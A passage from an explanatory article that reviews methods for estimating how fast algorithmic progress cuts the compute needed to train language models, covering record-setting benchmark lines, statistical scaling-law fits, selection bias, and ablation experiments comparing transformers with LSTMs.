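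Grok 4 distorts the results even more. Scher left it out of the main analysis because its compute estimate is less certain. When he included all the estimates, Grok 4 became the first model to reach 50, and the slope for that bucket rose from 2.1× a year to about 3 × 10^16× a year. This absurd figure depended on a rounding choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 49.9 more than four months earlier. Artificial Analysis displays that score as 50, but Scher didn't round it. If he had, Grok 4 would not have set a record, because it used far more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

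The lower buckets lack data on early models. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models almost certainly reached some of these scores earlier with less compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scores 8.3, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts at GPT-4's compute, even though GPT-4 scores four times as high, and this makes the later fall in compute look steeper than it was. This is one reason Scher gave the lowest buckets less weight.

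The fit also leaves out long stretches without a new record. In the bucket for a score of 10, the third and last record dates from April 2024, and no model in the data beat it before Scher's cutoff in December 2025. The slope of 70× a year describes only the first 13 months. Spread over the whole period, the same total fall in compute is between 5× and 6× a year. A line through the record-setting models alone therefore overstates the rate whenever progress stalls. A line through the lowest compute achieved by the end of each month would take these stretches into account.

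Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially for older models, as estimates awaiting independent testing, but the data feed Scher used omits these labels. A commenter objected that the early parts of the lines rest on numbers of unknown origin. Scher replied that the scores look reasonable, and that he got similar results using only data from July 2024 onward, a period for which Artificial Analysis had tested most models itself.

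Developers of recent models have also had more opportunity to tune them to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. The index gives heavy weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. All of this helps newer models reach a given score with less compute, even if they are no better at other work. Scher argues that people in 2026 will care about the tasks of 2026. That is a fair defence if the goal is to estimate how much compute it takes to build a useful model, but it means the same score stands for different abilities in different years.

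Reasoning models complicate the estimate further because they offset part of the saving in training compute by using more compute when they run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. The extra nine points moved it up one bucket, and almost two, with no change to its main training run.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that wasteful models were driving Scher's results. He named Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely seen as having used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He expected that the method would give rates much like those in earlier work if these models were excluded. He also questioned whether a single average is useful, since catching up with Grok or Llama may be much faster than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and an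 average wouldn't accurately describe either rate.

Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. He also pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B sets a record only in the bucket for a score of 25, where it isn't the most influential model, and that buckets without either model still show falls of 16× to 26× a year.

Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong. He still thought it significant that removing two data points had lowered the weighted mean so much, and he attributed nearly all of the drop to Grok 3. He prefers the median for this reason. Scher raised a weakness that partly supports Shah. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but nobody has a good estimate of its compute. If o1 had been in the data, Grok 3 might not have set a record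 and the slope would have been gentler. Shah didn't make much of this because he would usually expect missing models to push the estimate down rather than up.

Shah's broader objection is harder to answer. Scher had criticised Ho and colleagues for calling the method unreliable when their preferred method used fewer models. Shah replied that the method looks unreliable because the buckets disagree so widely and the answer changes a lot with choices that should hardly matter, not because of how many models it uses. Progress may really be faster at some levels than at others, but no plausible difference could explain a range from 2× to 30,000×.

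In reply, Scher agreed that the method doesn't justify confidence in any particular number, but he argued that most of the slopes, including most of the low ones, are still well above 3×. He added that he should never have believed in 3× as a rate for catch-up, since that figure covers only the main training run. Shah also considers 3× too low for catch-up, and finds 16× to 26× reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. By the end, their forecasts for the following year differed only modestly.

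I would put the remaining disagreement in terms of what each of them wants the number to mean. <br>

Shah is interested in the total cost of obtaining a given ability, so for his purposes benchmark tuning and longer reasoning make the measured rate too high. Scher mainly wants to know whether someone with a limited training budget can reach a given level, so longer reasoning matters less to him. For both questions, the evidence that catch-up is faster than 3× a year is fairly strong, but there is very little evidence for choosing between 10× and 50×.

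### Checks to run on an estimate of this kind

Scher published his data and code, so readers can repeat most of his checks or apply them to newer models. His main reruns gave these results:

| Models included | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 57× | 16× |
| Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 44× | 16× |
| Only models from July 2024 onwards | 71× | 17× |
| Only "confident" compute estimates | 47× | 13× |
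| All compute estimates | 55× | 70× |

A leave-one-out test shows how much a slope depends on any single model. Scher ran the test one bucket at a time, removing one record-setting model, working out again which models set records (others may take its place), refitting the line, and repeating this for each of the other record-setting models. In eight of the nine weighted buckets, the lowest slope from this test was still about 8× a year or more. In the bucket for a score of 10, the slopes ran from 1.15× to about ten million. The highest slopes were unstable in other buckets too. For a score of 40, removing one model could raise the slope from 16× to about 17,000×. Because the same model can set records in several buckets, a useful further test would remove each model from all of them at once and recalculate the combined rate.

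Comparing the median with the mean shows whether a few extreme buckets dominate. In the main analysis, the gap between 16× and 57× comes largely from the bucket for a score of 45. The median is usually safer, but it can fail when many buckets have the same problem. When all compute estimates are included, Grok 4 is the first model in four buckets, and the median rises to 70×. The weighted mean barely changes, but only because Scher had given those four buckets no weight.

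Restricting the data to confident compute estimates changes the combined rates only a little, but it changes some individual slopes a lot. GPT-4 drops out, and the rate for a score of 10, now based on two models, falls from 70× to 1.15× a year. The rate for a score of 5 falls from 16× to 3.2×. Grok 3 also drops out, but the slope for a score of 45 is still about 19,000× a year. That slope is now based on three models released within two months, over which the compute needed falls only about fivefold. Requiring at least three or four record-setting models, spread over at least a year, would exclude this bucket and every other bucket above 25.

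## Estimating the rate with a statistical model of compute, data and time

Fitting a line only to record-setting models leaves most of the available data unused. The main alternative is to choose a formula that relates performance to training compute and release date, then fit it to as many models as possible. The compute part of the formula estimates how much scaling helps. The date part captures improvement that scaling doesn't explain, and researchers convert it into a rate of algorithmic progress.

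Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a model's score, and models trained with the same compute gain 2.5 points a year from better methods. A year of better methods then improves the score as much as multiplying compute by about 3.2 (10^0.5, because 2.5 is half of 5). The two effects are hard to separate because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods.

### Image recognition

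Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in 2022. They obtained their nine-month halving time by fitting a formula based on scaling laws to more than a hundred image classifiers from the previous decade.

They also used the fitted formula to divide past gains among their causes by calculating Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45% from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. These shares are uncertain, with a range of 25% to 70% for algorithms. More than three quarters of the algorithmic progress came from using compute more efficiently, and the rest came from using data more efficiently.

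### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters (N) and extra data (D). With t as the number of years since a reference year, this gives

effective parameters = N × e^(n × t)

effective data = D × e^(d × t)

L = E + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

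Here n and d are the yearly growth rates that better methods add to effective parameters and effective data. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at rate n + d, and the halving time in months is 12 × ln(2) / (n + d). For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 13 months, the halving time would be 8.4 months.

The fit estimates how fast each part of the loss shrinks over time. Dividing that rate by the exponent α or β gives the growth rate n or d, so if the fitted exponent is too small, the estimated rate of progress is too high.

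Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from around 200 papers, with losses measured on two sets of Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard test. Only 231 came with a date, a parameter count, a dataset size and a usable loss. Near-duplicate models would have made the result look more certain than it was, so the main analysis used at most three from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

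They compared about 90 versions of the formula by cross-validation, fitting each version to all models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between the tests but keeps the exponents and the rates of progress the same. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate for each test.

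People usually quote the result as "about eight months", but the published versions differ:

| Estimate | Halving time | Interval | Same interval as an annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (March 2024), preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 1.8×–6.4× |
| First version, ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 1.6×–256× |
| Conference version (NeurIPS 2024), preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 2.1×–12× |
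| Conference version, pooled across formulas | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (95%) | 1.4×–133× |
| Later recalculation with updated data | about 7.6 months | 2.0–20.5 months (95%) | 1.5×–64× |

In the conference version, Ho and colleagues add that there is reason to doubt the very fast end of these intervals. The abstract's figure of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, is close to the pooled estimate, but the main text gives almost the same range as a 95% interval. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also reports that Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, the bug didn't change the numbers very much, but the article gives no corrected figures. Citations of the study should name the version and give the interval.

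The preferred formula's interval assumes that formula is right. The pooled intervals are wider because they include uncertainty about which formula is right, so they better represent the uncertainty in a forecast.

Some results from the fit are much less stable than the overall rate. The fit attributed most of the progress to better use of data rather than of parameters, but Epoch AI notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this. The split between scaling and algorithms is also rough, with Ho and colleagues attributing 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about a third of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2018 transformer, but about 7% of the gain between that transformer and GPT-3. The fits show no clear fall in the rate of algorithmic progress, so the share probably fell because developers started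 to scale up much faster.

### Using one score for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what current models can do. For their *Rosetta Stone* paper of 2025, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then related this score to training compute with a simpler formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

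The slope k measures how much extra compute helps. The constant b measures the quality of a model's methods, because a model with a higher b reaches higher capability with the same compute.

Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. To find how much compute now gives last year's capability, set the old and new formulas equal:

k × ln(new compute) + b + Δb = k × ln(old compute) + b

ln(old compute / new compute) = Δb / k

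The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) a year. The paper's central values are k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a capability of 2.00 this year, the same compute will give about 2.30 next year. Reaching 2.00 next year will take only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a sixth as much compute, which is why the paper's headline estimate is 6× a year.

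To estimate k without confusing scale with better methods, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of the three Llama families, where Meta used the same recipe at several sizes. The value of k that they applied to the whole industry therefore rests on 12 models from one company. Other ways of estimating k from the same collection of models give quite different rates:

| Source of k | k | Growth of b per year | Annual factor (95% interval) |
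|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (1–50× across families) |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) |
| All models, regression that includes date | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20× (7–40×) |

The last two rows show how much the estimate depends on the treatment of time. If the analyst fits one line through all models and ignores their dates, the fit attributes gains from better methods to compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. This makes k too large and the rate too low, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The regression in the last row avoids this bias by estimating the effects of compute and date together, but the two rise together so closely that the data provide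 little information about how much each contributed.

The choice of k has such a large effect because it enters the calculation twice. If capability at the frontier rises by ΔC a year and the logarithm of compute rises by g, then Δb = ΔC − k × g. Dividing by k gives

ln(annual factor) = ΔC / k − g

With a smaller k, compute accounts for less of the observed gain, so more of the gain is attributed to algorithms. Each point attributed to algorithms is also equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Llama 3.1 has a low k, which is why it gives such a high rate. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs and are more suspicious of its estimate, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

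They also tried two checks that don't need a fitted k. The fixed-score method gave a median of about 10× a year. The other check followed the best models within narrow bands of training compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With k = 0.168, that median is equivalent to about 11× a year, which is somewhat faster than the headline 6× but well within its uncertainty.

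The estimate also depends on which models define the trend in b. The 6× figure comes from models that had the highest capability when they appeared. Using the models with the highest b instead raises the estimate to about 9×, with a range from 3× to 40×. Like fixed-score lines, this approach tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

### When better laboratories use more or less compute

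The 2024 formula and the regression that includes date both ignore differences in the quality of laboratories' methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that these differences bias the estimates if laboratories with better methods tend to use either more compute or less than others.

A made-up example with two laboratories shows the problem. As in the example at the start of this section, a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points and methods improve by 2.5 points a year, so the true rate is 3.2× a year. Both laboratories increase their compute tenfold from one year to the next. One has better methods, worth 2 extra points in both years. That laboratory uses ten times as much compute as the other in case A and a tenth as much in case B.

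| Laboratory and year | Compute in case A (FLOP) | Score in case A | Compute in case B (FLOP) | Score in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, year 1 | 10^24 | 50 | 10^25 | 55 |
| Better, year 1 | 10^25 | 57 | 10^24 | 52 |
| Ordinary, year 2 | 10^25 | 57.5 | 10^26 | 62.5 |
| Better, year 2 | 10^26 | 64.5 | 10^25 | 59.5 |

An analyst who knows only the compute, dates and scores will compare the two laboratories within each year. In case A, the larger model always scores 7 points more, so a tenfold increase in compute seems to add 7 points instead of 5. Each laboratory gains 7.5 points between the years, and the analyst credits 7 of them to compute. This leaves 0.5 points for better methods, which gives a rate of 10^(0.5/7), or about 1.2× a year.

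In case B, the larger model scores only 3 points more. The analyst attributes 3 of the 7.5 points to compute and 4.5 to better methods, which gives a rate of 10^(4.5/3), or about 32× a year. Both fits pass exactly through all four points, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that the rate is wrong.

Either case could hold. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and methods, as in case A. But a company with better methods may not need to scale as far to release a leading model, as in case B. GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute, looks like case B. Companies also see how well their methods work in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, so the quality of their methods and the scale of their models are probably related.

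To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year, about half the study's estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the size of the dataset, the fit gave 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%, so a moderate negative correlation could produce roughly the published estimate even if true progress were half as fast. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

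Whitfill also compared the study's data exponent β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments in which methods stayed fixed. Because the growth rate is a time coefficient divided by this exponent, he suggests as a first pass that the study may overstate the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce an annual multiple of 2.7× to about 1.1×.

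That correction is probably much too large. Whitfill himself notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and one of them is easy to check. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues includes a fixed minimum loss of 1.69, while the versions fitted in the 2024 study generally leave such a floor out. According to the formula with the floor, 1% more training data would lower the total loss of a model like Gopher by only about 0.035%. A formula without a floor would need a data exponent of about 0.035 to match this, even if all laboratories had identical methods. (The exponent would be larger for models trained on much less text.)

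Leaving out the floor also shrinks the time coefficient, so the ratio of the two coefficients may barely change. Ho and colleagues found that including the floor made no practical difference to their halving times. Much of the ninefold gap could therefore come from the shape of the formula rather than differences between laboratories. Whitfill's general argument still holds, but the 2024 study cannot show the size or even the direction of the bias.

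The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates k within model families, which removes part of the problem because all models in a family come from the same laboratory and use the same methods. But differences between laboratories can still distort the trend in b, as they distort fixed-score lines.

Comparing models from one company avoids the assumption that different companies are equally efficient. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert this difference into algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. However, this is only one pair, and OpenAI had much stronger models to use as teachers by the time it trained the newer one.

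Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments that vary compute and methods independently. Another option is to find events that change how much compute a laboratory uses without changing the quality of its methods. Such events may be rare. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries, for instance, would shrink training runs but also leave researchers with less compute for developing better methods.

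### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same reasoning to a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Their formula for the rate has the same form as the one for the capability score:

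ln(annual factor) = (yearly growth of ln horizon) / slope − (yearly growth of ln compute)

They estimated the slope from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families fairly well, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 37%.

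The relation levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this may be because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its larger models had more parameters but no more data. When they adjusted compute for how well each model balanced parameters and data, the common slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

The resulting rate is 1.265 in natural-log units, or about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. Whitfill and colleagues note that this is close to the 2024 study's 3×, but that their figure includes post-training and the earlier one doesn't. They call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate and advise caution, because the slope is based on only two families.

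The agreement with the 2024 study is less reassuring given the estimates in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which are 20× a year from Llama 3.1 and 8× from Qwen 2.5, a model family Ho and colleagues added when they included distilled models. The slopes do not explain the discrepancy. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability scores and time horizons, their k becomes 0.44 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen 2.5, both close to the 0.45 of Whitfill and colleagues.

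Most of the difference comes from how fast capability rose. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The frontier of the *Rosetta Stone* scores rises at a pace equivalent to a doubling every four to five months. The following rates use the slope of Whitfill and colleagues and assume that training compute grows 4.1× a year:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Implied algorithmic progress |
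|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× a year |
| 5 months | 9.5× a year |
| 4 months | 24× a year |

METR saw signs that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four in 2024, so the 3.5× estimate is best read as an average over several years. If capability has recently been rising faster without a matching rise in training compute, the same method gives a much higher current rate. Two people could accept the same slope and still estimate rates that differ by a factor of seven because they chose different periods.

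### Assumptions to look for

A formula that contains only compute, data and time assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at a given date. This is the most important assumption to check. Mertens and colleagues relax it by adding a term for each developer to their regression. This accounts for a constant advantage, but not for a laboratory that improves faster than its rivals as it scales up. Estimating the slope within model families also helps, if the families are representative of models at the frontier.

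The formulas also assume parallel curves, meaning that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In the *Rosetta Stone* formula, progress therefore raises b and leaves k unchanged. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this assumption in that paper. In the 2024 study, they tried formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred formula. We therefore can't determine from the data whether the proportion saved depends on scale, though experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some important gains grow with scale.

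The assumption of parallel curves matters most in long extrapolations. The trend Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies a total saving of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but they found no direct example of a saving even half that large in their data. They warn that the result doesn't mean someone could use modern methods to match a very large model with a tiny one. A rate estimated near the frontier may not apply to small training runs.

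Finally, most of these formulas assume that progress is a smooth exponential, but real progress can come in jumps. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, they estimated that it improved performance as much as a 7.2× increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 46×. That is nearly two years of average progress. A smooth curve spreads this gain over the surrounding years, so it can describe the long-run average well but be badly wrong about any particular year.

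Treating progress as a function of calendar time also leaves out its causes. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that progress depends on the compute available for experiments and is not limited by researchers' time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. When they apply it to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the predicted date at which an AI model can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. A forecast that combines slower compute growth with an unchanged rate of algorithmic progress assumes that the two are independent. The historical fits don't establish this, because compute and methods improved together throughout the period they cover.

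## Measuring gains by experiment: removing innovations, scaling old methods and timed training contests

Experiments avoid the main weakness of the statistical fits, because the researcher can vary methods and compute independently. The basic experiment compares an old training recipe with a new one:

1. Train models of several sizes with the old recipe, tuning settings such as the learning rate, and record the compute and loss.
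2. Do the same with the new recipe.
3. Choose a loss that both recipes reach and find the compute each needs to reach it.
4. Divide the old recipe's compute by the new recipe's. The result is the compute-equivalent gain at that loss.
5. Repeat at other losses to see how the gain changes with compute.

A gain that changes with compute has to be quoted at a stated scale.

### Removing one innovation at a time

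An ablation runs the comparison backwards, starting from a modern recipe and removing one component. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach. Gundlach and colleagues found small gains:

| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
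|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals after each layer's main operation | Rescaling them before it | 1.87× |
| SGD, a simple rule for updating parameters | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Fixed wave patterns to mark word positions | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

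Multiplying such gains overstates the total. The product, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, is 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9× when they compared the complete modern recipe with the LSTM directly. (The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave 6.28×.) They suggest that removing a part from a modern design does more damage than its absence did in an old design, because designers chose the other parts to work with it. Similarly, a 1910s engine would look worse in a modern car than it did in its original one.

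The shortfall may be smaller than these two numbers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues took the single gains from individual training runs but the combined gain from curves fitted across many model sizes. A footnote also gives combined gains from individual runs. The single gains from four changes made to the transformer since 2017 multiply to 3.55×, while the combined gain is 1.33× from the fitted curves and 2.7× from individual runs. For the whole move from LSTM to modern transformer, the single gains multiply to about 7.8×, and the combined gain from individual runs is 5.9×. When both figures come from individual runs, multiplying the single gains overstates the combined gain by about a third, rather than nearly threefold.

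A separate set of experiments also found that the combined gain was only slightly smaller than the product of the separate gains. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the transformer's attention calculation. In the smaller model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. Multiplying gains is therefore a reasonable first guess for a few changes to the same architecture, but multiplying the gains from a decade of papers will probably give too high a total.

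### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations account for a total gain of less than 10×, while the statistical fits of Ho and colleagues imply about 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by comparing whole training recipes at different scales.

Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones and can process all the tokens of a training text at once. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family.

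To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach the more demanding loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much (26 times in the first version). The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased. With C as training compute in FLOP and 1.9 as the loss that no amount of compute would remove, the fitted curves are

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

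modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

Setting the two losses equal gives the LSTM compute that matches a given transformer run. Dividing it by the transformer's compute gives

gain ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × (transformer compute)^0.39

The exponent is 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

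Most other changes helped by about the same factor at every size in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" without the four post-2017 changes, and its loss fell almost as fast with compute as the modern transformer's (an exponent of 0.089 against 0.093). Replacing AdamW with SGD also had little effect on the exponent.

The other gain that depends on scale comes from replacing the Kaplan advice, which favoured larger models, with the "Chinchilla" rule. Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed that rule, recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the Kaplan advice give 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

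They didn't train models to measure this gain. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as correct, calculated the loss that the Kaplan allocation would give, and then found the smallest budget that reaches the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The resulting saving changes with compute in an unusual way:

| Compute under the Kaplan allocation | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
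| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP and diverge above it, so a developer who worked only at that scale would have seen no benefit from the new rule. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the Kaplan advice, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear for many models.

Putting everything together for 2023 levels of compute, they extrapolate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The move to a transformer with the Kaplan allocation contributes 352×, and the Chinchilla rule another 3.7×. The remaining 2.6× comes from the smaller changes and from mixture-of-experts designs, whose gain of 2× they took from other papers. Because gains multiply, shares of the total have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale:

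log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

So two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. In the first version, the total was 6,930× and the scale-dependent share was 89%. The revision halved the total, but the annual rate over the 11 years from 2012 fell only from 2.2× to 2.1×. The statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues, 22,000×, was about 3× the original total and is about 6.5× the revised one. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations could explain part of the gap, and the statistical estimate may also be too high.

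### Why the rate depends on the reference method

When a gain grows with compute, it can rise every year without anyone improving an algorithm. Suppose a developer adopts the modern transformer and never changes the recipe again, but increases its training compute by 4.1× a year, the historical rate for notable models. The fitted curves give these results:

| Year | Training compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the year 0 recipe |
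|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 37× | 1× |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 64× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 111× | 1× |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 193× | 1× |

Algorithmic progress appears to run at 1.73× a year (4.1^0.39) when measured against the LSTM, but there is no progress when measured against the developer's own recipe. Both measurements are correct. The recipe does save a growing amount of compute compared with what an LSTM would need at each new scale, but the developer obtained all of that growth by buying more compute.

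Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a mixture-of-experts transformer. In the first version of their paper, the mixture-of-experts model's measured gain grows by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM but stays at 2× when compared with an ordinary transformer.

This is a problem for forecasts that extend a historical rate. If much of the past rate came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same pace. And to estimate how fast developers are improving on the methods of 2026, a forecaster needs a rate measured against a current recipe rather than the methods of 2012.

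Some innovations work best in large training runs, so smaller developers don't get their full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute. If so, a developer subject to hardware restrictions would lose some algorithmic efficiency as well as raw compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At the 40 tokens per parameter used in the scaling runs, its training compute would be about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule. GPT-3 used more than a million times as much. The claim that transformers have a growing advantage at small scale is based on actual runs, but the 3,360× figure is extrapolated far beyond them.

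Such extrapolations depend heavily on the difference between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.75× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured point fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. That range is less informative because the altered curves no longer match the measured losses. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

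The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001. Tuning is a more serious worry. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap. To reduce this risk, Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, a method against overfitting that older LSTMs relied on, because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in one test. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single layer they used. But they couldn't search for the best settings at every size, and poor tuning of the old method makes progress look faster than it was.

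The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved. Everyone trained on the same dataset, so the experiments could not measure gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate the gain from data at no more than 3× and from tokenizers at about 1.7×, but considered both estimates too uncertain to include in the total. The experiments included no post-training and measured loss rather than performance on useful tasks.

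Sanderson and colleagues agree that the transformer's benefits depend on scale. They compared published training runs for translation systems. An older English-to-French system needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a transformer at least matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a reduction of about 23×. A second comparison gave about 52×, so they estimate 20–50×. This is somewhat lower than the 77× from the scaling curves, but it comes from different tasks and compares the transformer with different models.

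Sanderson and colleagues, unlike Gundlach and colleagues, think mixture-of-experts models bring most of their benefit at large scale. They estimate a gain of 7–11×, whereas the total of 3,360× includes a constant 2× for these models. The 11× is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. The 7× comes from a better-controlled comparison with an ordinary transformer that used the same compute per token. If the gain does grow with scale, the total is too low for the largest models.

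Their own training runs give less support to a neat division between innovations that depend on compute and those that don't:

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
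| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

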